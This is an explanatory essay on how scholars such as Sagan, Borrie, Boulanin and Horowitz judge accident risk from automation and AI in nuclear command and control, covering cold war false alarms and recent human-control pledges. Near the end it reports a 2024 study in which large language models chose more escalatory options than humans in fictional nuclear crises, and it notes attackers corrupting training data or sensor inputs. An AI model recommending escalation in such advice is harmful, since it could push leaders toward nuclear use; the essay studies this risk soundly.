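# How scholars of AI in nuclear command and control judge the risk of accidents

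## What did Scott Sagan find about accidents in nuclear forces?

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, sensors, computers and communications that a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and send or withhold the order to launch. The United States and the Soviet Union began automating parts of it in the 1950s. Between 2019 and 2023, several scholars asked whether more automation, and artificial intelligence in particular, would make a nuclear accident more likely. Their work includes the essay collections from a project that Vincent Boulanin led at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, beginning with *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019); the paper *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), by Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green; and James Johnson's book *AI and the Bomb* (2023). All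 of them draw, some much more than others, on *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by the political scientist Scott Sagan, which is not about AI. Sagan used the US military's own records of nuclear accidents and false warnings to study why they had happened.

"Accident" covers two routes to war. Horowitz and colleagues use "accidental escalation" for an escalatory act that a state did not intend, caused by a malfunction, human error or incomplete control over its forces. A missile launched by a wiring fault would be an example. Inadvertent escalation is a deliberate act that unknowingly crosses an adversary's red line, such as a planned test launch that the other side mistakes for an attack.

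### From sensor to launch order

Sagan's cases are hard to follow without knowing how warnings travelled. In the United States of the late 1970s, they started with radars and satellites. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System gave about 15 minutes' notice of a Soviet missile, and infrared satellites gave 25 to 30. A missile from a submarine near the coast might leave three to seven minutes. The signals went to computers at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Those computers turned the signals into messages and sent them automatically to displays at the Pentagon's National Military Command Center, at its backup site, and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Some sensors also reported directly to SAC and the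 Pentagon, and these direct reports were very important in 1980.

Duty officers then compared their displays in a telephone conference. If the threat still looked real, they moved to a Threat Assessment Conference. The next level was the Missile Attack Conference, which brought in the president and the secretary of defense. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, described the lower levels in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon put Odom on a conference call because a West Coast radar had reported, with high confidence, that a submarine missile was about to land off Oregon. It was a false alarm. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that Odom told Brzezinski the experience had made him wonder "how to use the remaining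 four or five minutes".

If a president had ordered a launch, machines would also have helped to transmit the order. Detection and the transmission of orders were thus partly automated, while people handled assessment and decision. John Borrie, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute, writes in Boulanin's volume that until the 1980s both superpowers seemed reluctant to give assessment and decision to machines; the reported Soviet "Dead Hand" system came closest to doing so. However, SAC sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines without waiting for a decision from the top, even on warnings that its officers knew to be ambiguous, because a bomber on the ground is an easy target.

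### Two theories of accidents

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) describe two prominent sociological schools of thought on how organisations cause or prevent accidents. Sagan set out to test them against each other.

The pessimistic view comes from Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents*. Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable over time in any system that has both interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, the parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot readily understand. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow each other quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack, so an unexpected problem can spread before anyone works out what is happening. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they result from the structure of the system and can happen without anyone being unusually incompetent.

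High-reliability theorists, among them Todd La Porte at Berkeley, observed by contrast that some organisations run hazardous technology with remarkably few disasters, and they looked for the practices that explained it. They credited redundancy (backups for people and equipment), leaders who put safety first, a strong safety culture built on training and discipline, and learning by trial and error.

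The two schools predict different things about nuclear forces. If the optimists are right, errors should be rare, backups should catch them, and each error should lead to a repair. If Perrow is right, a historian with access to the files should find strange combinations of small failures, backups that made things worse, and the same kinds of mistakes repeated. Neither theory predicts when a catastrophe will happen or how often to expect one.

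Sagan added politics to Perrow's structural argument. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a book-length debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, he argued that some people in an organisation want safety while others want larger budgets, more output or a promotion, and that the second group often wins. That is also why dangerous systems get built at all.

Sagan deliberately chose to study US nuclear forces because they had money, military discipline, firm civilian control and strong reasons to fear an accident. If Perrow's pattern appeared even there, he argued, other states should expect worse. The method's weakness is that the outcome of most concern never occurred, so the test rests entirely on near misses and on judgements about how near they were.

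### The Cuban missile crisis, 1962

Sagan gave two chapters to October 1962, when SAC was at its highest alert of the cold war. At the start of the crisis, SAC put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. It then fired the tenth over the Pacific in a previously scheduled test. Nobody in the responsible organisations had considered that Soviet intelligence might know about the warheads and misread the launch. No US safeguard caught the problem, but the Soviet side did not react. Two routines that were each reasonable alone had combined to create a danger, as in the accidents Perrow described. The danger was inadvertent escalation, since the launch itself was intentional.

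Other incidents ended safely because of luck or one person's quick thinking. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at what turned out to be a bear climbing the fence. The alarm system then sounded the wrong signal at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots there ran to their aircraft believing that war had begun. An official drove onto the runway to stop them. Later that week, a US spy plane strayed over Siberia, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it but did not fire.

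On 28 October NORAD was told that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. A radar operator had inserted a test tape simulating such an attack just as a satellite came into view near Cuba. The absence of an explosion showed that the warning was false. That is a poor safeguard, because it works only after a commander might have wanted to respond.

At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, officers seriously breached the safety rules by rewiring their Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them immediately and on their own authority. After the crisis, according to Sagan's chapter, someone altered the evidence to keep higher authorities from finding out.

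The Malmstrom officers faced a real problem, which the political scientist Peter Feaver named the always/never dilemma. Political leaders want nuclear weapons that always work when they give the order, and that never go off or leave the silo otherwise. These demands conflict. Extra locks and confirmations help prevent an accidental or unauthorized launch, but they could also block an ordered one, since an enemy strike might kill the people who hold the keys. In a crisis, the pressure is to make sure the weapons will work, and at Malmstrom it led officers to break the rules. The same pressure leads planners to build tight coupling into nuclear forces on purpose, so that they can retaliate promptly, which is why Sagan thought it so hard to remove.

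### Thule, 1968

High-reliability theorists see redundancy as the main remedy for accidents. If two safeguards each fail once in a hundred trials, and their failures are independent, both should fail together only once in ten thousand. Sagan's chapter on the radar base at Thule, Greenland, is about what happens when failures are not independent.

The base at Thule gave the first warning of missiles coming over the Pole. If the link to the base went dead, SAC could not tell a communications fault from an attack, so NORAD installed "bomb alarm" sensors there to report a nuclear explosion. SAC wanted certainty and its own source of information, so it kept a B-52 circling overhead to watch the base. The bomber belonged to the airborne alert force and carried thermonuclear weapons.

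On 21 January 1968 a B-52 on this mission caught fire and crashed onto the sea ice near the base. The conventional explosive in its bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but safety features that engineers had insisted on prevented a nuclear explosion. Sagan found that nobody at the Pentagon or SAC headquarters had foreseen such a crash while planning the flights. If there had been a nuclear explosion, the alarms would have reported it just as the base and the bomber fell silent, and every backup would have wrongly confirmed an attack. Civilian officials ended the airborne alert that year, but SAC went on planning to fly armed B-52s over Thule in future crises.

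I would call this Sagan's best case — except that the argument depends on a detonation that good design prevented.

Sagan returned to the subject in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), written after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when experts were urging Congress to put more guards at US nuclear sites. The article gives three ways in which extra protection can backfire, which the designer Don Norman summarised in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). The first is common-mode problems, where one cause defeats several safeguards at once. For instance, an added guard may be an insider who helps thieves. The second is shirking, where each person assumes that somebody else is checking. The third is overcompensation, where people who feel safer take larger risks. Bunn replied in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that these arguments show only that planners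 must think carefully about how many guards to use, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit. Bunn notes that Sagan concedes this. The Thule case has the same limit, since it shows that a backup can cause harm but not how often this happens.

### False warnings at NORAD, 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning displays and then on screens at SAC and the Pentagon. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive calls that a distortion because test software had passed into the live system. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

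Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the episode to President Carter in a report that Odom (1979) passed on in *NORAD False Alarm*. The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars and satellites were working normally and showed none. Officers noticed the mismatch within about a minute and judged the warning false in less than six minutes. Later accounts differ. The National Security Archive puts the number on the screens at 1,400, and Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, whereas Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level.

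The 1980 alarms had a different cause, a faulty chip worth 46 cents. When NORAD had nothing to report, its computers sent the command centres a string of zeroes, and the chip began putting in random 2s. Brown described what followed in a memorandum to Carter, the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). On 3 June SAC's display showed 2 missiles, then 200, then 2,020. The Pentagon's showed 200, then 220 that had supposedly already landed. SAC's crews started their engines, and the Pacific airborne command post took off. The sensors had detected nothing, and NORAD's own screens, which got their data by another route, stayed clear. The alert lasted about half an hour. Technicians installed a software trap to catch any repeat, but when the fault came back three days later, the trap missed it and SAC's crews started their engines again.

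Accounts also disagree about the best-known moment of these months. Robert Gates, later secretary of defense, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, called back to say 2,200, and then called off the alarm a minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone Carter. Gates blamed exercise tapes, so the National Security Archive dated the call to 9 November 1979. Borrie, in Boulanin's volume, and Kimball both date it to 3 June 1980, and Borrie gives the first figure as 220. June seems more likely. Borrie places the alarm at 02:26, Brown recorded a count of 220 at the Pentagon that night, and Odom wrote afterwards that he had monitored the call. According to the US State Department's *National Security Policy*, Carter also wrote on Brown's November report that someone should have told him immediately, which would be odd if his own adviser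 had been a minute from calling him. The figure of 2,200 matches nothing in Brown's memorandum, and Gates may have merged the two alarms in his account.

These are the best cases for the high-reliability school, because officers checked the computers against independent sensors. Brown concluded in November that the system "corrects errors before they cascade in a dangerous way". Sagan read the same events as normal accidents. A test program and a cheap component had each produced a false attack in a way the designers had not anticipated, and the outcome was calm partly because of timing. If a Soviet missile test had coincided with the alarm, or the two governments had been in a crisis, officers might have launched bombers or done worse. Such a coincidence was plausible, since Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, told Carter that duty officers dismissed most Soviet test launches quickly,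 but that a few lasted long enough for SAC to take precautions.

### Why the organisations learned slowly

Sagan found the high-reliability account weakest on learning from accidents. After an accident, leaders gain by blaming an operator, since that clears them and is easier than changing a procedure. Operators know this, so they keep quiet about their mistakes. Secrecy makes learning harder because outsiders who might ask awkward questions never see the records. A strong military culture can also turn into concern for the organisation's reputation. Sagan wrote in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* that after 1962 the military did not change the procedures behind the Vandenberg, Malmstrom and Tampa incidents, and that US commands repeated the accident-prone operations during the alert of October 1973.

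The files on 1979 and 1980 partly support this. Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, called Brown's November explanation an "unbelievable fuzzy-ball" from which nobody could tell what had happened. In June Brown proposed to be "brutally honest internally" while making the repairs with as little publicity as possible. Yet the commands did learn some things. NORAD launched fighters in November 1979 but not in June 1980. *3/6 June False Indications*, a military talking paper from the National Security Archive, records a new rule that SAC would wait for NORAD to express confidence in a warning, or for direct sensor data, before sending crews to their aircraft. This is the kind of trial-and-error learning that La Porte's school describes, though it took three false alarms in ten days.

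### The objection that nothing happened

The obvious reply to Sagan is that no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, and Horowitz and colleagues know of no accidental war. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, Brzezinski (1978) told Carter that the warning system had produced seven false alarms since 1960 and that NORAD's commander had placed no confidence in any of them. Waltz argued more generally, in his debate with Sagan, that states will look after their weapons because they have every incentive to do so.

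Sagan answered that avoiding disaster by luck is weak evidence that a system is safe. He compared the superpowers' passage through the cold war to "walking across thin ice", where one crossing does not prove that the ice will hold the next time. This argument is stronger for Tampa and Vandenberg, where no safeguard prevented disaster, than for June 1980, when the sensors and the duty officers did what the system's designers had intended. But a theory that predicts eventual disaster without giving a rate is consistent with any number of quiet decades, so the argument has to rest entirely on the near misses.

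In 1994 the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* printed an exchange on Sagan's book. Perrow welcomed the book as an extension of normal accident theory, but La Porte, in "A Strawman Speaks Up", objected to the test itself. He protested that the Berkeley researchers had described how a few organisations achieved unusually good records and had never claimed that such practices could rule out serious accidents. Sagan argued in his own contribution for a political theory of reliability, concerned with whose interests safety serves inside an organisation. If La Porte is right, Sagan mainly showed that the practices favoured by a rival theory failed more often in nuclear forces than official confidence had suggested, rather than refuting the theory. The declassified record supports this narrower conclusion far better than it supports a victory for Perrow.

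## Why do the SIPRI authors want warning and launch kept apart?

Boulanin's project at SIPRI studied how machine learning and autonomous systems might affect relations between nuclear-armed states. In machine learning, software picks up patterns from data, so programmers do not have to write every rule. The team held workshops in Stockholm, Beijing, Colombo and New York over two years, and published three volumes of essays, on the Euro-Atlantic region, East Asia and South Asia. Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues then presented their own conclusions in *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020). Among the contributors, John Borrie uses Sagan most directly, in Boulanin's first volume, and the final report adopts his main recommendation.

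### Borrie's dumb-bell

According to Borrie, the superpowers turned to automation because both wanted to be able to launch on warning, that is, to fire their own missiles before the enemy's had landed. That left leaders a few minutes to decide, and faster machine processing of radar and satellite data gave them more of that time to think. Both sides also built in backups, although Borrie notes, following Perrow, that the extra complexity could itself cause failures.

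Borrie compares the nuclear command and control system to a dumb-bell and concludes that "The weights should not touch." One weight is detection and early warning. The other is everything that follows a decision to launch, such as sending the orders and guiding the missiles. Machines already do much of the work at both ends. The bar between them is assessment and decision, which people have kept for themselves as far as outsiders know. Borrie worries that AI will shorten the bar, and that algorithms might eventually handle detection, assessment and the decision itself. He cites Perrow, Sagan and Paul Bracken, another scholar of nuclear command, on hidden interactions between parts of a system that are supposed to be independent.

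Sagan's cases illustrate the reasoning. In 1979, a simulated attack put air defence fighters on alert, but officers then checked the sensor data and cancelled the alert. If software had carried the warning straight into launch preparations, the error could have gone much further before anyone checked. Warning and launch were closer together at Strategic Air Command, where bomber crews started their engines before anyone had confirmed the warnings.

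Borrie's best example is a Soviet false alarm in September 1983, when the satellite warning system reported five missiles on their way from the United States. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted the report because an American attack with only five missiles made no sense. He was right. The satellite had misidentified light reflected off clouds as missile plumes. Boulanin and colleagues add that Petrov's team had checked other intelligence and could not settle the question, so he relied largely on instinct when he told his superiors that the alarm was false. US practice was to compare independent kinds of sensor, but the Soviet system did not always have a second kind to compare.

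Petrov's case shows that a sceptical person between warning and launch can stop a false alarm, but it is weaker evidence that such a person usually will. His reasoning worked because the false attack looked absurdly small. The false attack of 1979 was far larger and came from software written to simulate a real one, so someone relying on common sense alone might well have believed it.

### Dead Hand

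The Soviet Union came closest to joining the weights with Dead Hand, which it brought into service in 1985. Its leaders feared that a US first strike could kill them and destroy most of their missiles, and that American missile defences would then stop the rest. Accounts of the system differ. In Borrie's, it worked roughly like this:

1. The leadership sent a preliminary command that allowed the nuclear forces to accept a launch order.
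2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
3. If they found one, the system tested its communication links to the leadership.
4. If the links were dead, launch authority passed to the duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. Those officers could fire Perimetr rockets, which would broadcast launch orders by radio to silos, submarines and bombers.

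Borrie treats Perimetr as a set of signal rockets that Dead Hand could use, while Boulanin and colleagues treat Perimetr as the Russian name for the system that the West calls Dead Hand. It is also unclear what Russia operates today. Boulanin and colleagues mention reports of an upgrade and unsubstantiated remarks by President Putin suggesting that the system might be active again.

One argument for Dead Hand was that it improved safety, because leaders who were sure of retaliation could wait when a warning looked doubtful instead of launching before it was too late. But the Soviet Union kept Dead Hand secret, so the system could not make US leaders more cautious. The United States had similar signal rockets but never built them into an equivalent system because it feared an accident.

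Dead Hand left the last step to people, so warning and launch were not fully connected. Borrie doubts that this was much of a safeguard. He quotes the journalist David Hoffman's description of the duty officer as "just another cog in an automatic, regimented system". Commanders had drilled these officers repeatedly to follow a checklist, and if every condition on it was met, they would probably do what they had practised. Bruce Blair, a former US Air Force officer, made the same point about American missile crews, who also wait in a bunker to carry out preset instructions.

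A checklist can also make a system safer. The rule that Strategic Air Command added to its checklist after the false alarms of June 1980 did so by pointing officers to independent evidence. In Borrie's account, Dead Hand's officers had only the system's own readings, and one of the conditions was silence from the leadership. Sagan had worried about the same inference, from silence to attack, at Thule. If the leadership had already switched Dead Hand on, an accidental nuclear explosion that also cut the lines to Moscow would have looked exactly like the attack the system was built to detect.

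### When two warnings share a fault

The people between a warning and a launch need other information to check the warning against. Boulanin and colleagues therefore recommend that no launch decision rest on a single source. They want different types of sensor, different pattern-recognition algorithms and, where the algorithms use machine learning, different training data.

A made-up example shows why the differences matter. Suppose that a radar and a satellite each report an attack wrongly once in 1,000 checks, and that their errors are independent. Both will be wrong together only once in a million checks:

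1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

If a shared fault also made both sensors wrong together once in 10,000 checks, joint errors would rise roughly a hundredfold, to about 101 per million. Each sensor's own error rate would rise only from 1.0 to 1.1 per 1,000, so engineers who tested the two channels separately could easily miss the problem.

Using one AI model for both channels is an obvious way to create such a fault. The radar and the satellite would still break down separately, but the same software would interpret both signals and could misread both for the same reason. In the worst case, both displays just show the model's output. If the model is wrong once in 1,000 checks, both displays are wrong together once in 1,000 checks, a thousand times as often as the independent sensors would be. An officer would think two sources had confirmed the attack when there was only one.

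Buying two models might not fix this, because two teams that worked from similar simulations could build the same wrong assumption into both. Engineers can train a system on data from missile tests and space launches, but nobody has recorded a large nuclear attack. Boulanin and colleagues make a similar point about software meant to predict a nuclear strike, whose developers would have to rely on war games.

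Cross-checking also raises the chance of missing a real attack. If each of two sensors misses one real attack in 1,000, a rule that both must agree will miss nearly two. This is the always/never dilemma again, and governments may not weigh missed attacks and false alarms equally. Lora Saalman, one of the SIPRI researchers, argued in *Fear of false negatives* (2018) that Chinese experts worry more about missing an attack than about a false alarm. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* describes this as a fear of missing a fast, precise or stealthy strike, and lists it among the pressures for wider and faster use of AI. A government with that fear has a reason to act when either sensor reports an attack, which is the opposite of what Boulanin and colleagues recommend.

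### Does AI create new risks or worsen old ones?

Boulanin and colleagues worry most about premature adoption. A state afraid of falling behind may lower its safety standards to field AI sooner, and in a nuclear force even a small error in a peripheral system could have dramatic consequences. Machine learning makes this worse because its failures are hard to predict. A system may do well in training and then fail when conditions change slightly, and its engineers may be unable to explain why. Boulanin and colleagues want states to keep machine learning out of command and control until there is a reliable way to test it.

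They also describe a trap in which commanders adopt automation to gain time, but faster systems speed up the fighting, which leaves less time and makes still more automation look necessary. The less time people have, the greater the risk of accidental escalation.

The workshops discussed a modern Petrov incident, in which a machine-learning system reports a false attack and leaders have minutes to respond. Participants disagreed about how dangerous this would be. Some thought officers would trust the new system too much because it was usually better than the old one. A Russian expert replied that "Petrov incidents actually happen all the time" and that states with weapons on alert already cross-check their warnings. Others answered that a poor and insecure state might skip these checks, and they repeatedly cited North Korea. But North Korea, India and Pakistan reportedly lacked early-warning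 systems or weapons ready for immediate launch. The states that seemed most likely to skip checks were therefore the least able to launch on a false alarm, at least outside a deep crisis.

That reassurance is weaker now, at least in South Asia. According to SIPRI's governance report, India now keeps Agni missiles in canisters, which allows it to mate the warheads in advance. The report adds that India has reportedly been negotiating to buy long-range warning radars from Russia. During the fighting of May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming BrahMos carried a nuclear warhead.

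Several contributors to Boulanin's first volume held that AI worsens old nuclear risks but does not create new ones, so the remedies already exist: no-first-use policies, lower alert levels and more openness between governments. A year later, Boulanin and colleagues wrote that AI also creates new risks, because machine-learning systems are opaque and can be manipulated.

The earlier claim fits the cold war record fairly well. False warnings of attack, rushed decisions and misplaced trust in machines all came before machine learning. Opacity is not entirely new either, since NORAD never managed to reproduce its 1979 failure. But in 1980 technicians could trace the fault to a chip and replace it, whereas a model that misreads a cloud has no broken part. Nobody intended the accidents that Sagan studied, but an enemy can cause errors in a model on purpose by feeding false signals to the sensors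 or corrupting the training data. A deliberate attacker would look for a weakness that both warning channels share, and the chance of both being wrong could then not be calculated as if they failed independently.

So the old remedies still work insofar as they give leaders more time, which helps no matter what caused the false warning. Testing and cross-checking are less dependable than they were. Unfortunately, Boulanin and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect Russia or the United States to take their missiles off high alert or to promise no first use.

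They did not think AI would start a nuclear war by itself. In SIPRI's *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*, which announced the final report, Saalman called AI technologies "enablers" and said they were unlikely to trigger one. Political tension and misread signals would matter at least as much.

### AI outside the nuclear system

In Borrie's picture, the danger to human judgement comes from the two ends of the dumb-bell. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, instead examines AI in conventional forces, especially decision-support systems, which organise information for commanders, predict events or recommend actions. A leader could keep full control of nuclear launch and still rely on such a system to understand what the enemy was doing.

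The SIPRI authors argue that AI is good at puzzles, such as working out where a missile will land, and much worse at mysteries, such as what an adversary intends. Nuclear crises depend largely on intentions. They also cite a 2024 study of fictional nuclear crises in which large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, often chose more escalatory options than human participants did. Fictional crises differ greatly from real ones, and the models studied are now old. Still, the finding bears on Borrie's argument, because such advice would reach leaders at the point where he was counting on human judgement.

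Conventional weapons can also threaten nuclear forces directly. The United States uses the same satellites to detect nuclear and conventional attacks, so a strike on them could look like preparation for nuclear war. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian early-warning radars and strategic bomber bases, and Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists drones among the aerospace attacks that might justify nuclear use. Chernavskikh and Palayer worry that a state that thinks its retaliatory forces are vulnerable may feel pressure to use them first. Keeping warning and launch apart would not remove that pressure.

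### What governments have promised

In a 2020 report, Boulanin and colleagues noted that no formal agreement stopped any nuclear-armed state from fully automating its command and control. They suggested a ban, and several governments have since made political statements on the issue.

In 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States set out principles for nuclear-armed states in a joint paper for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That year's US Nuclear Posture Review, which SIPRI quotes, promised a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until a person approves. In September 2024, Pakistan and the three Western powers endorsed a summit document that called for human control over nuclear decisions. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle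 in Lima that November.

Five of the nine nuclear-armed states had endorsed the principle of human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had taken no clear official position, although the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces has called replacing a human in such decisions "currently impractical". Some non-nuclear states dislike the principle because their officials fear that insisting on human control might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons look legitimate. Their objections led the United States to drop the principle from a wider declaration on military AI in 2023.

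Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that superintelligence, the Trump administration's term for advanced AI, should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*; quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) that this agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. China's account had only a general line about keeping AI "always under human control" (quoted in Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). Neither side has explained how the agreement will work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and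 Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Bessent's version is broader than the Lima statement because it covers all major military actions, but less of it is in writing.

These pledges rule out a machine that decides on its own to launch nuclear weapons. They leave a great deal open:

- AI that classifies a radar signal as a missile, or merges data from several sensors
- AI that selects targets or drafts options for a president
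- AI that steers a nuclear weapon after a person has ordered its launch, as in Russia's planned underwater drone Poseidon
- AI in conventional and cyber operations that threaten another state's nuclear forces

The American phrase about "informing" decisions could cover warning software, but SIPRI found that governments have not specified which actions must remain under human control. A government could keep every one of these promises and still use a single AI model to process data from both its radars and its satellites, and other governments would struggle to find out. Boulanin and colleagues pointed out that inspectors would have to read the code of a nuclear command system even to verify a ban on full automation, and they doubted that any nuclear-armed state would allow it.

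## When do Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green think automation is safe?

In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues expected automation to make nuclear forces safer where mature technology handles predictable tasks, and more dangerous where a machine meets a situation its designers never considered. They were more open to automation than Borrie was, but they doubted that people would reliably exercise judgement, and a promise to keep a human in the loop is useful only if that person does. They also thought that much depended on training, screen design and the organisation's habits, and they draw on Sagan to discuss these.

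### Predictable tasks and new situations

Horowitz and colleagues mostly use "automation" to mean software that follows if-then rules written by experts. Airliner autopilots work this way, and nuclear forces have used such software for decades. It does not get tired or distracted, and it can quickly sort sensor data or pass on orders.

Automated missile targeting can make an accidental launch less or more dangerous. The United States reportedly aimed its missiles at the open ocean in peacetime, which would make an accidental launch less harmful. Leaders could accept this partly because computers could reportedly restore the wartime targets in ten seconds. Russian missiles, however, reportedly return to their wartime targets automatically if they launch without a flight plan, so a missile launched that way by accident would head for the United States.

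Rule-based software is also brittle, meaning it works well under known conditions but can fail badly outside them. In 2007, eight F-22 fighters lost their navigation, fuel systems and some of their communications because of a software fault as they crossed the international date line. The date line's location was well known, so a situation is "predictable" only if the programmers remembered to consider it. Automation also tightens coupling, because machines can act too fast for anyone to intervene.

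Horowitz and colleagues treat machine learning separately and judge it too immature to run nuclear operations without human control, because attackers can fool it and a system may learn something its designers did not intend. They expect cautious government bureaucracies to adopt it late. Nearly all their historical evidence therefore comes from older software, which makes it more useful for understanding how people treat machines than how machine learning fails.

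### Where Sagan comes in

Horowitz and colleagues cite Sagan, among others, for the claim that a military's reliability depends at least as much on its bureaucracy as on its technology. Engineers may know how to build a safe system, but the organisation still has to spend time and money on safety and give up some military effectiveness. Airlines can put safety first, but a nuclear force also has to be ready to launch at a moment's notice. They repeat Sagan's judgement that fully meeting both halves of the always/never dilemma is "impossible".

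Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green also argue that militaries have a strong bias towards human control, because the destructive power of nuclear weapons makes officers and politicians cautious. But they see reason to doubt that the same bureaucracies will manage automation well, given the safety record of nuclear forces, for which they again cite Sagan.

Both can be true, because caution works best when someone faces a single alarming decision, such as whether to hand launch authority to a computer. Horowitz and colleagues expect automation to "creep" into nuclear operations as states modernise their forces. If it does, nobody may ever face such a decision. In Sagan's cases, too, people at Thule and Vandenberg added a flight or kept to a test schedule without choosing to run a large risk.

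### Evidence that people trust machines too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence suggests that it is wrong. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested for it with a flight simulator in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Some participants had a very reliable but imperfect automated aid, and others did the same monitoring task without one. According to the summary quoted by Horowitz in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), the people without the aid did better. Those with it missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its wrong advice even when their training and other, fully accurate indicators contradicted it.

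That result is a problem for anyone who relies on cross-checking, as Boulanin and colleagues do, because a second sensor cannot correct the first if the officer ignores it. But a mistake in a simulator has no real consequences, and an officer on missile watch, who knows how serious a mistake would be, may be more careful.

Early in the 2003 Iraq war, US Army Patriot air defence missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft. People had the final say over firing in both cases. Horowitz and colleagues report that Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question" among the crews. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, blame a wider mix of human and technical failures that left the operators without effective control. The Army has since trained crews on such scenarios.

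Stanislav Petrov faced similar pressure in 1983, in the most famous near-accident with an automated warning, but he did not give in to automation bias. His computer reported an attack with the "highest" confidence, a siren sounded, and a red screen flashed "launch" and "missile strike". Petrov reported a malfunction, though he later put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. Depp and Scharre add that Soviet ground radars had not detected any missiles, which gave him another reason to doubt the warning.

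Horowitz and colleagues describe a less familiar Soviet example, VRYAN, a computer program that the KGB developed to track the balance of strength between the superpowers. It was supposed to show Soviet leaders when they would have to strike first to stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to submit information that matched what the leaders already believed about American intentions. The program turned that information into figures, which the leaders, most of whom had backgrounds in engineering, may have found more convincing than other advice. During Able Archer, a NATO exercise in 1983, Moscow allegedly raised the readiness of its forces in case the exercise was the start of an attack.

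Soviet leaders had feared an American first strike for years, so it is hard to know how much VRYAN added to that fear. The case still extends Sagan's list of dangers, because it involves a danger that did not require any component to fail.

### Why a person in the loop may not help

Besides being prone to automation bias, people who rely on a machine lose practice at doing the job themselves, and they may not know how it will react. The pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing everyone on board, had manual control but misunderstood how the aircraft's automated systems would respond. Depp and Scharre also think it is unrealistic to expect someone to watch a machine passively for hours, then notice its one mistake and take over.

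This is harder in nuclear warning because a good peacetime record can mislead. Officers may come to trust a system after watching it work for years, even though nobody has data on how it would behave in a nuclear crisis, when they would need it most.

Better screen design is one partial remedy. Petrov's satellite had detected a flash of light, and the computer interpreted it as a "launch". Horowitz and colleagues argue that a screen reading "flash" would have been safer, because it would have told Petrov what the sensor had measured and left him to consider the cause. Depp and Scharre similarly argue that software that detects a missile taking on fuel should report "fueling", not "preparing to launch". But interpreting such a report adds a step for an officer who may have only minutes. Careful wording also would not have helped at NORAD in 1980, when the faulty chip generated false warnings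 of missiles that no sensor had detected.

### What a single alarm is worth

Even an officer who trusts the machine exactly as much as its test results justify can misread an alarm. Suppose that one check in a million coincides with a real attack, and that the system catches 99% of attacks and wrongly reports one in 10,000 of the other checks. These figures are invented, since nobody knows the true rate of attack. In 100 million checks:

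- 100 would coincide with a real attack, and the system would catch 99 of them.
- About 10,000 would produce a false alarm.

Only 99 of roughly 10,100 alarms would be real, or about 1%. An officer who hears that the system is "99% accurate" could easily ignore how rare attacks are and wrongly conclude that the chance of an attack is 99%.

There is a strong argument for cross-checking alarms with a second sensor of the same quality if the two sensors' errors are independent. Both sensors would detect about 98 of the 100 attacks, and both would give a false alarm at the same time only about once, so about 99% of joint alarms would be real.

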